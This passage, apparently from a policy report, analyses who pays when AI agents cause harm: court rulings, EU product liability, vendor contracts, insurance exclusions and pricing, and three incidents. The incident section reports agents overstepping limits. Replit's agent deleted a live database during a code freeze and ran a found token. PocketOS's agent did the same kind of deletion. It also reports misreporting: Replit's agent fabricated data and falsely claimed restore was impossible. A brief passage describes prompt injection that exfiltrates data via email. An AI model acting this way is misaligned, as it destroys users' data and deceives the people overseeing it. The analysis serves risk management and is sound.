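On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, because everything passed through the user's browser, so he concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

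Amazon reasonably replied that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. But the Act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. He limited the decision to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under accident law.

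On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's next request to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has ordered Perplexity to pay damages.

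The August ruling helps companies that provide agents more than businesses that use them. If a distributor sends an agent to a supplier's website, the distributor is probably the one accessing the site. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recommends that agent providers avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. A provider can do this by running the agent in the user's browser, without making the agent any less autonomous.

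A website's owner can also block an agent without going to court. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms for users. Losing access could do more harm than a lawsuit to a business that depends on one supplier's website.

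Users can also sue over the data an agent collects about them. On 27 November two users of Perplexity's Comet browser filed a proposed class action alleging that the browser sent the company the full addresses of pages they visited, even after they had switched off its access to their browsing history. They want $5,000 per violation under California privacy law, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. If a court awarded that amount for 100,000 violations, Perplexity would owe $500 million. The court hasn't ruled yet.

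Hacking law requires intent, so it is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a system when nobody asked it to. Smith treated the assistant as a tool, so a court would probably look for a person who intended the break-in. A company that neither ordered nor expected it would have a good defence under the Act. The victim could still sue for negligence, arguing that the company should have tested the agent or restricted its internet connection.

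### Product liability and Europe's new rules

Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It has been unclear whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

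The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds an AI model into its own product can be liable as the product's manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable for a defective component.

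Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use for professional purposes, so a family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs. The dental firm can't claim for the loss of its patient database, but a patient injured by a missed appointment might be able to claim for the injury.

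The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If that patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the agent's logs. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, which does not settle what caused her injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

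Keeping logs looks like the safer choice for a company. Without them, it might avoid the first presumption, since it can't disclose what it doesn't have, but it would struggle to show that its agent worked properly, and the rule on technical complexity might help the patient instead.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a company that substantially modifies an older agent after that date may bring it under the new rules. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

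In the EU, each country's own law still mostly governs claims that a company used an AI agent carelessly. The European Commission proposed common rules in 2022, in an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that a company's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

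Product liability gives developers the strongest reason to limit agents that can affect someone's health or delete personal files, and much less reason to limit agents that can delete only a business's records.

### What the vendor's contract leaves to the customer

When an agent damages the business that bought it, the contract usually decides who pays. To make the vendor pay, the business must show that the vendor broke a promise and that the contract doesn't exclude the resulting loss. Both can be difficult. Software vendors commonly disclaim any promise that the product will be error-free, and AI vendors often make the customer responsible for checking what the system produces. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and lost data, which are the main losses when an agent deletes a database.

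A liability cap limits whatever liability remains, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and many contracts or national laws make exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's legal costs and damages if an outsider sues. AI vendors often indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but this doesn't help when an agent deletes data. Customers may also have to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from how they used the agent.

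Suppose the dental firm buys its agent from a vendor for $40,000 a year, and the agent deletes the patient accounts. Suppose also that the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and that the firm is liable to the clinics and to one injured patient. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Item | Amount | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data, overtime and refunds | $150,000 | The firm |
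| Clinics' lost income | $600,000 | The firm, under its contracts with the clinics |
| One patient's injury | $100,000 | The firm, if the patient sues it |
| The most the firm can recover from the vendor | $40,000 | The vendor |
| Left with the firm | $810,000 | |

The firm bears about 95% of the loss, and all of it if the vendor's contract excludes lost data. It could cap its own liability in its contracts with the clinics, but the clinics would then bear more of their lost income. The patient signed neither contract, so the vendor's cap doesn't bind her. If she lives in the EU and the new rules apply, she could claim against the vendor directly, and the directive prevents the vendor from excluding that liability by contract.

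Under this arrangement, the firm has a much stronger reason than the vendor to keep the approval step. The vendor sets the agent's default behavior but risks at most $40,000 of the firm's $850,000 bill, plus any damage to its own reputation. A firm that accepts broad default permissions without reading the contract may assume that the vendor will pay for any harm they cause.

### Damage inside the company and damage outside it

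For research inside an AI developer, it matters whether an agent harms the developer itself (first-party loss) or someone else (third-party harm). If a research agent deletes the developer's training data or ruins a month of experiments, the developer loses money but has nobody to sue, except perhaps a supplier whose equipment or software failed. Shareholders might sue the directors for failing to oversee the company, but Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, generally requires them to show bad faith, and an expensive research mistake would rarely be enough to show it.

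If the same agent breaks into a hospital's computers and delays treatment, injured patients can sue the developer for negligence, even if they bought nothing from it and it hasn't released the agent as a product. A liability cap in the developer's customer contracts wouldn't limit their claims. The main limits would be the difficulty of proving that the developer's carelessness caused the injuries and, for a very large harm, the developer's ability to pay.

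An internal project can still cause different kinds of loss. A research agent that can read customers' conversations could expose private information without accessing another company's computers. One that rents computing power or sends emails can make promises to people outside the company. Liability gives the developer a reason to remove those permissions or require approval before the agent uses them.

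The developer could also reduce its legal risk by sealing off its research environment while letting the agents in it run experiments and design their successors without approval. An agent like Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could then gain a great deal of authority before it harmed anyone with a right to sue.

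## Insurance contracts: what is excluded, covered and required

The vendor's contract left the dental firm with $810,000 to pay, so the firm would turn to its insurers. If they pay, the firm has less reason to keep its approval step. The ordinary firm in the theory section kept the step only because an accident would bring a $20 million legal bill. If an insurer took over that bill and charged the same premium with or without the step, the firm would drop it. But an insurer can also restrain a company, by refusing to cover its agents or by covering them only if the company meets certain conditions.

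### Silent coverage

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies without AI in mind. A policy that neither names nor excludes AI losses gives silent coverage, so the insurer may or may not have to pay. Coverage is often likely because these policies use broad terms. National Law Review gives the example of an AI transcription tool that causes a patient to receive the wrong dose. This is an ordinary healthcare claim, which the policy should cover unless it has a specific exclusion. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent coverage, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

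*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares silent AI coverage with the "silent cyber" problem that followed the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when companies claimed for cyber losses under policies not written with such losses in mind. Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, responded by requiring property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020.

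An insurer with silent coverage carries a risk that it hasn't priced. AI can also make a familiar risk larger. A second National Law Review article points out that a chatbot's bad answer may reach thousands of customers, rather than the one who receives an employee's bad email, and that an agent may carry out a bad plan as well as recommend it. Joe Lam helped write the AI exclusions at Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers. He argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover the customer at all.

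### What the exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three exclusions in January 2026 that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures outsiders, damages their property or, for example, defames them. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | AI-related claims it removes |
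|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI |

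CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), consists of one sentence and a definition. The sentence excludes coverage for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition describes generative AI as a trained system or model "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. CG 35 08, also from the Insurance Services Office, uses the same definition.

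This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. A language model can write text and code, so an agent built on one seems to meet the definition even while it is deleting files. Leung and colleagues read the forms more cautiously, counting only three of the 55 AI threats they studied as directly excluded by the public wording, though they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering another optional exclusion specifically for agentic AI, which would make it harder for policyholders to argue for coverage.

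The words "arising out of" also favour insurers. Courts usually take them to require only some causal connection, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Requiring a person to approve the agent's commands therefore makes accidents less likely but may not restore cover. If the dental firm's programmer approves a faulty command and a patient is hurt as a result, the agent's command is still a cause of the injury, along with her approval, so the exclusion could apply.

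Berkley's exclusion applies to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person", so an accountant who never uses AI might lose cover for a mistake that began with a client's chatbot. It also applies to failures to spot AI-generated content from others and to claims about the insured company's own AI policies. Hamilton Select, another insurer, excludes professional liability claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

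Policyholders can challenge very broad wording, because courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer that wrote them. National Law Review suggests that a definition wide enough to include predictive text is open to this argument. Insurance Journal reported that, as of July 2026, there was no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions.

### Permission to exclude

Insurers generally file new policy forms with state regulators before using them. A review of these filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state. One insurer may file in many states, so the number of insurers is probably far smaller than the total. The article describes the actual rollout as limited.

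The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* lists AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley among the insurers that asked regulators to allow AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and reports that regulators are approving the requests. But AIG told The Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times republished, that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so its right to use the exclusions is weak evidence that it will use them.

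George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells the cover that these exclusions remove, so he had an interest in wide adoption. In July 2026, Lam still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but told Insurance Journal that an insurer with aggressive exclusions could lose customers to its rivals.

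Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is pressing insurers not to exclude AI. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if their insurer did so. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports his argument that AI is often a new part of an old risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, adds that there have been very few claims so far.

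Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising. Studer's point about causes is still a good one, because nearly every business uses AI somewhere. The shortage of claims is weaker support, because it also leaves insurers with little to base a price on. Marsh itself concedes in its letter that agents and autonomous decisions may create "genuinely novel exposures".

### Insurers that offer AI cover

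Cyber insurers have mostly moved the other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes endorsements (additions to a policy) confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Some also cover payments that an employee makes after receiving faked instructions. However, a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

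A small group of companies sells policies specifically for AI:

- Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. It has offered a version of this cover since 2018, mainly for models whose performance declines over time.
- Armilla, which arranges cover through Lloyd's, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by the former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has a $50 million policy for agents.
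- Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review reports that it will cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, as well as runaway bills for AI use.

Cowbell's policy is close to what the dental firm needs, but much depends on how the policy defines authority. An agent with permission to delete anything doesn't exceed its authority when it deletes the wrong accounts. The firm might then have to argue that the command was an inaccurate or unsafe output, which the policy also covers. If the firm had given the agent narrower written permission, it could make the simpler claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

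Leung and colleagues tried to measure the market by comparing their 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where they could find a public position, 52.7% were offers of cover, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. They note that the first figure is an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if a product page mentioned it, and the contracts may cover less. Bloomberg Law describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

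### An agent with a valid password

Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that somebody broke in. When an AI agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, it used a working credential and no attacker was involved. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that such a loss may not trigger a cyber policy, and that a company's chance of payment falls as it lets AI do more by itself. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an AI agent can count as an attacker.

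The dental firm's coverage would depend on why its agent deleted the accounts. If a criminal had hidden instructions in an email that the agent read, the firm could say that an outsider had gained access through the agent, though its insurer might disagree. If the agent got the date wrong, there would be no outsider to blame. Cyber policies vary much more in their wording than general liability policies, however, and some are broad enough to pay even then.

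Applied to the invented $850,000 loss, the problem looks like this:

| Loss | Amount | Policy the firm would probably try | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data, overtime and refunds | $150,000 | Cyber | Nobody broke in |
| Clinics' lost income | $600,000 | Errors and omissions, which covers clients' losses from a firm's mistakes | An AI exclusion, if the policy has one |
| One patient's injury | $100,000 | General liability | CG 40 47, if the insurer has added it |

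The firm could collect on all three policies or on none, and it may not know which until it claims.

### Ten thousand claims from one model

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are independent. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it expects about 100 claims, or $100 million, and the total will usually fall within $20 million of that. But if all the customers use the same AI model, the risk might instead be a 1% chance each year that a faulty update costs every one of them $1 million. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

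One AI failure can affect many customers at once, and insuring more customers doesn't spread the risk because they all depend on the same model. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem in their study, and found no public product that covers it. Some insurers exclude such events.

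Narrow permissions would help. If every customer's agent needed approval to delete live data, programmers at many of those companies would probably stop the faulty command. The insurer therefore has a stronger interest in approval steps than any one customer does, so insurers may plausibly start to demand them.

### Do insurers decide how much autonomy agents get?

PYMNTS, a payments news site, suggests that insurers could become private regulators of AI agents by tying cover and premiums to permission controls, human approval, monitoring and logs. Hindustan Times attributes a similar view to insurers and brokers, but gives no example of a company that cut an agent's permissions to get cover. For now this is mainly a prediction from people in the insurance business and the press that covers it. There is a precedent in cyber insurance, where insurers turned disputed risks into conditions for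 cover, according to research cited by Leung and colleagues.

AI insurers impose some conditions. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and checks the customer's risk management against international standards before agreeing to cover it. Armilla refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1, and it could readily use that audit to require approval steps or restricted passwords. Testudo, by contrast, promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Competition could weaken these conditions if customers prefer insurers that ask fewer questions.

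A better test of whether insurers regulate autonomy is how they treat agents that can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can carry out a simple attack on such an agent by hiding an instruction in an email that makes it send back the data. Filters catch most known versions of this attack, but removing any one of the three permissions prevents it. An insurer that regulated autonomy would charge more to cover agents with all three, or refuse to cover them. Leung and colleagues found that current public products don't appear to price this risk, though they think insurers should consider it when choosing customers and setting conditions.

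Application forms may already have some influence on how much autonomy companies give AI agents. National Law Review warns that inaccurate answers about AI could give an insurer grounds to cancel the policy after a serious claim. Suppose the dental firm states that a person approves every deletion, and a programmer later switches on an automatic mode to save time. The firm could lose cover for the accident it bought the policy to insure against. A finance director who understood this would have a strong reason to lock the setting, but only if the form included the question and somebody told the programmers how the firm had answered it.

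Newsmax also mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to take out a special policy instead. The insurer changed which policy the firm bought, but the example doesn't show that it changed what the agent could do.

### A price for each run

Premiums could influence permissions more precisely than exclusions do. Xu and colleagues propose pricing risk based on the agent's activity log, the customer and the task. They argue that a single price per model would be crude, because a command that is harmless on a test copy may be ruinous at a bank.

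Their method scores each action in the log. The score rises with how much the action could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the run and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The method then multiplies the result by how hard the action is to undo, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Fixed rules convert the scores into a probability p of a claim and a size S for the loss. The expected claim is

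p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

In this formula, v measures how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps, D is the deductible, C is the most the policy pays, and E means the average. Suppose the dental firm's agent has a 1% chance of causing a $150,000 loss, with v at 90%, a 10% customer share, a $10,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit. The expected claim is 1% × 90% × 90% × $100,000, or $810. If an approval step cut the probability to 0.1%, the expected claim would fall to $81, and the firm would pay a lower premium for keeping the step if the premium were based on the expected claim.

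Xu and colleagues tested log-based pricing on 25,000 simulated runs by four kinds of customer. A single price per product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while the log-based price differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run and financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would eventually leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

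The test is partly circular, because the log-based price and the losses come from the same set of rules. Experts who checked 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295 unchanged, but this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The more useful finding is that, in the earlier test on 1,000 coding runs, the method reduced severe losses as much as a panel of AI reviewers did, while sending 18.8% of runs for review instead of 51.3%.

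To stay solvent, the simulated insurer needed both better prices and an extra charge for the worst 5% of cases, and fewer customers then bought the policy. The method works only for an agent with a defined job and fixed permissions, because the insurer needs similar past runs to compare. Xu and colleagues rule out open-ended exploration and self-improving loops, which would exclude much of what an AI developer wants its research agents to do.

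### Developers carry most of their own risk

The largest AI developers have ordinary corporate insurance, including general liability and cyber policies, but their possible losses far exceed the policy limits. Insurers that specialise in AI told The Wall Street Journal that these liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers profit from alarming figures, but Studer, who buys cover for clients, also says there is too little of it. Lewin-Smith says the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but it doesn't exist. Testudo initially declined to cover AI developers. Munich Re does insure companies that design models, but its $50 million limit would cover only 0.5% of a $10 billion loss.

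Kvist says the planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn attention to these gaps, and Anthropic's prospectus discusses the company's own insurance. Small policies still sell because they show regulators and investors that an outsider has tested the technology and is willing to risk some money on it.

A developer without enough insurance pays for its own accidents until its money runs out, so in principle it has more reason to be careful than an insured one. But it has no insurer with the power to stop it. Weil proposes compulsory cover to give insurers that power. The hypothetical developer in the theory section gained $500 million a year from removing its approval step and faced a 5% chance of a serious accident. A $50 million policy would pay it at most $2.5 million a year on average. If the insurer required the approval step, the developer would do better to cancel the policy,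 unless losing it scared investors enough to outweigh the gain.

Directors' and officers' insurance may have more influence, because it protects executives' own money when somebody sues them personally. In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI controls. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the new White House AI task force, suggested on social media that insurance could help enforce such an agreement. He wrote that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny the executives cover.

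This could affect research that stays inside the company. If shareholders sued the directors, an ignored warning about a research agent would be good evidence of bad faith. An executive who might have to pay personally has a strong reason to act on such a warning. However, Sacks was describing a possibility, and the same threat could lead executives to discourage written warnings.

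## Incident reports: what companies changed after an agent did damage

Contracts and court rulings determine who pays for an agent's mistake. Accident reports can show what a company does next, so they offer a test of the theory section's prediction that the company will block the action that caused the damage and keep using the agent. There are first-hand accounts of three accidents at businesses: one on the coding platform Replit, one at the software firm PocketOS and one inside Amazon.

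### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin is a software investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people building software companies. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and an AI agent writes it. He used Replit, which supplies the agent and hosts the finished app and its database. By 17 July he was enjoying himself and had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

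The next day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He had also announced a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. By SaaStr's account, he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

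Fortune reports that the agent said it panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The technical cause is clearer. The freeze existed only as text in a chat, and the agent had write access to a single database used for both testing and live data. Lemkin had assumed that each had its own database.

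The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and had his records back by 19 July. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described this feature. It also doubts that such a hastily built project should be called a production system, and notes that Lemkin didn't publish his full exchange with the agent.

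Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on X on 20 July with what was in effect an apology, calling the deletion "unacceptable". He also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Replit then made several changes, and Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* names Lemkin's case as one it wants to prevent:

- Replit split each app's database in two. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the split for new apps, and SaaStr says Replit promised to move existing apps over automatically. In Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live data but can't modify the live database.
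- Replit made it easier to restore a whole project. From 1 August the agent could also consult the company's documentation (Replit (2025) announced this in its changelog), which should make false claims about backups less likely.
- Replit added a planning mode, in which the agent discusses the work without changing any code.

Customers still had no way to enforce a code freeze. Lemkin tried another one on 20 July and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this, and according to the announcement that PulseAugur reproduces, the normal building mode remains the default. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the live database when the customer approves them at publication. A customer who forgets to confirm that a column was renamed loses the data in it. The ban on writing to live data covers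 databases that Replit manages, so customers who connect an outside database may not be protected.

Lemkin went back to using Replit the day after the deletion. According to SaaStr, he later gave a talk at Replit about building more than ten production apps through vibe coding, and people had used those apps over 750,000 times. SaaStr also reports that his company had three human staff and at least 21 AI agents in 2026.

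### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a test copy of the system). The agent encountered a credential error and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

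The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, and it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also let its holder delete live data. He says Railway never warned him of this. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups seemed to be gone too, because wiping a volume deleted them, according to Railway's documentation.

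On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers and published his account on X, where it received more than 6.8 million views.

Railway had a better copy in the separate disaster backups it keeps at another site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane agreed, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours to learn whether recovery was possible. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got all its data back.

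Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its API, which programs use to send commands directly, deleted volumes at once. Within days Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. An agent can still send the command that deleted PocketOS's data, but people now have two days to reverse it.

Crane wanted something stricter, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out any valid request. Unlike the delay, waiting for someone to answer a text message would interrupt those scripts.

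Railway did less about its tokens. It already offered narrower ones, and its *Public API* page describes a project token that works in only one environment. A token limited to the test copy would probably have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access, and promises to take "another look" at this. Railway still had no read-only tokens in August 2026, when a customer, dimau, asked about them in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although Crane's agent already had written rules against destructive actions.

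The delay also doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data inside a database without deleting the volume, and asked for the same help PocketOS got. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent with the database password could cause that kind of loss just as quickly.

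Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any change by Cursor or Anthropic. Crane does report that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in the product's planning mode in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite being told to run nothing. A planning mode like the one Replit added therefore restrains an agent only to the extent that the software enforces it.

Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day. Railway (2026) also continued to expand its own agent's access, and in August 2026 began letting customers connect the agent to their Notion documents, project plans and error reports, though each connection works only for the person who set it up.

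### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it two months later in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system used by customers. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

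Amazon disputes this account. It says a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) caused the outage, and that a person or any other developer tool could have made the same mistake. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. The company still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

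The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, it also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the incident was an internal failure that Amazon doesn't count as an AWS outage.

Whether the AI was to blame matters less for permissions than it first appears. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. So somebody either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and the public accounts don't establish which. If an engineer approved it, the existing approval step failed, and Amazon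 responded by involving a second person.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to defend Kiro. Gizmodo reports that the company has encouraged its engineers to use Kiro instead of rival tools, and that many would prefer Claude. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one.

### The three cases compared

| | Replit | PocketOS | Amazon |
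|---|---|---|---|
| Permission held | Write access to the live database | A token with control of the whole Railway account | An engineer's access rights, broader than intended |
| Act | Deleted the database during a code freeze | Deleted the volume holding the live database | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment |
| Loss | About 1,200 executive and 1,200 company records, later restored | More than 30 hours of disruption; data later restored | A 13-hour interruption to one service, according to the Financial Times |
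| Who bore it | SaaStr; Replit offered a refund | PocketOS and its car rental customers | Amazon, and any customers who needed the service |
| Changed afterwards | Replit's agent lost write access to live databases | Railway made the deletion reversible for 48 hours | Amazon required peer review for production access |
| Did use continue? | Yes | Yes | No report that Amazon withdrew Kiro |

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the vendor made the published change, not the business that suffered the loss, which makes sense because one change by a vendor protects every customer. Damage to their reputations seems a likelier reason for the changes than liability, because a vendor's contract usually limits what it owes and both vendors acted within days, before any court could have ordered them to pay. Crane's call to his lawyers may have added some pressure on Railway, but no lawsuit appears in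 these accounts.

### Accounts from people with something to lose

No independent party publicly investigated any of these accidents. Crane wrote his post while his business was in crisis, and it contains at least one inconsistency. He quotes an early reply from Cooper on X but later complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly. Abdelwahab's post also advertises Railway's tools for agents, one of which he says makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Lemkin was writing for a large online audience, and Amazon was defending its own product.

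The accounts are most reliable where opposing sides agree. Crane and Railway both say the token had too much power and the API deleted live data without a delay. They disagree about who should have noticed. One customer on Railway's forum sided with the company, saying people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file".

Incident databases add less information than their number of entries suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* lists one report for the PocketOS deletion. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the accident caused "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. Counting losses from such entries would overstate them.

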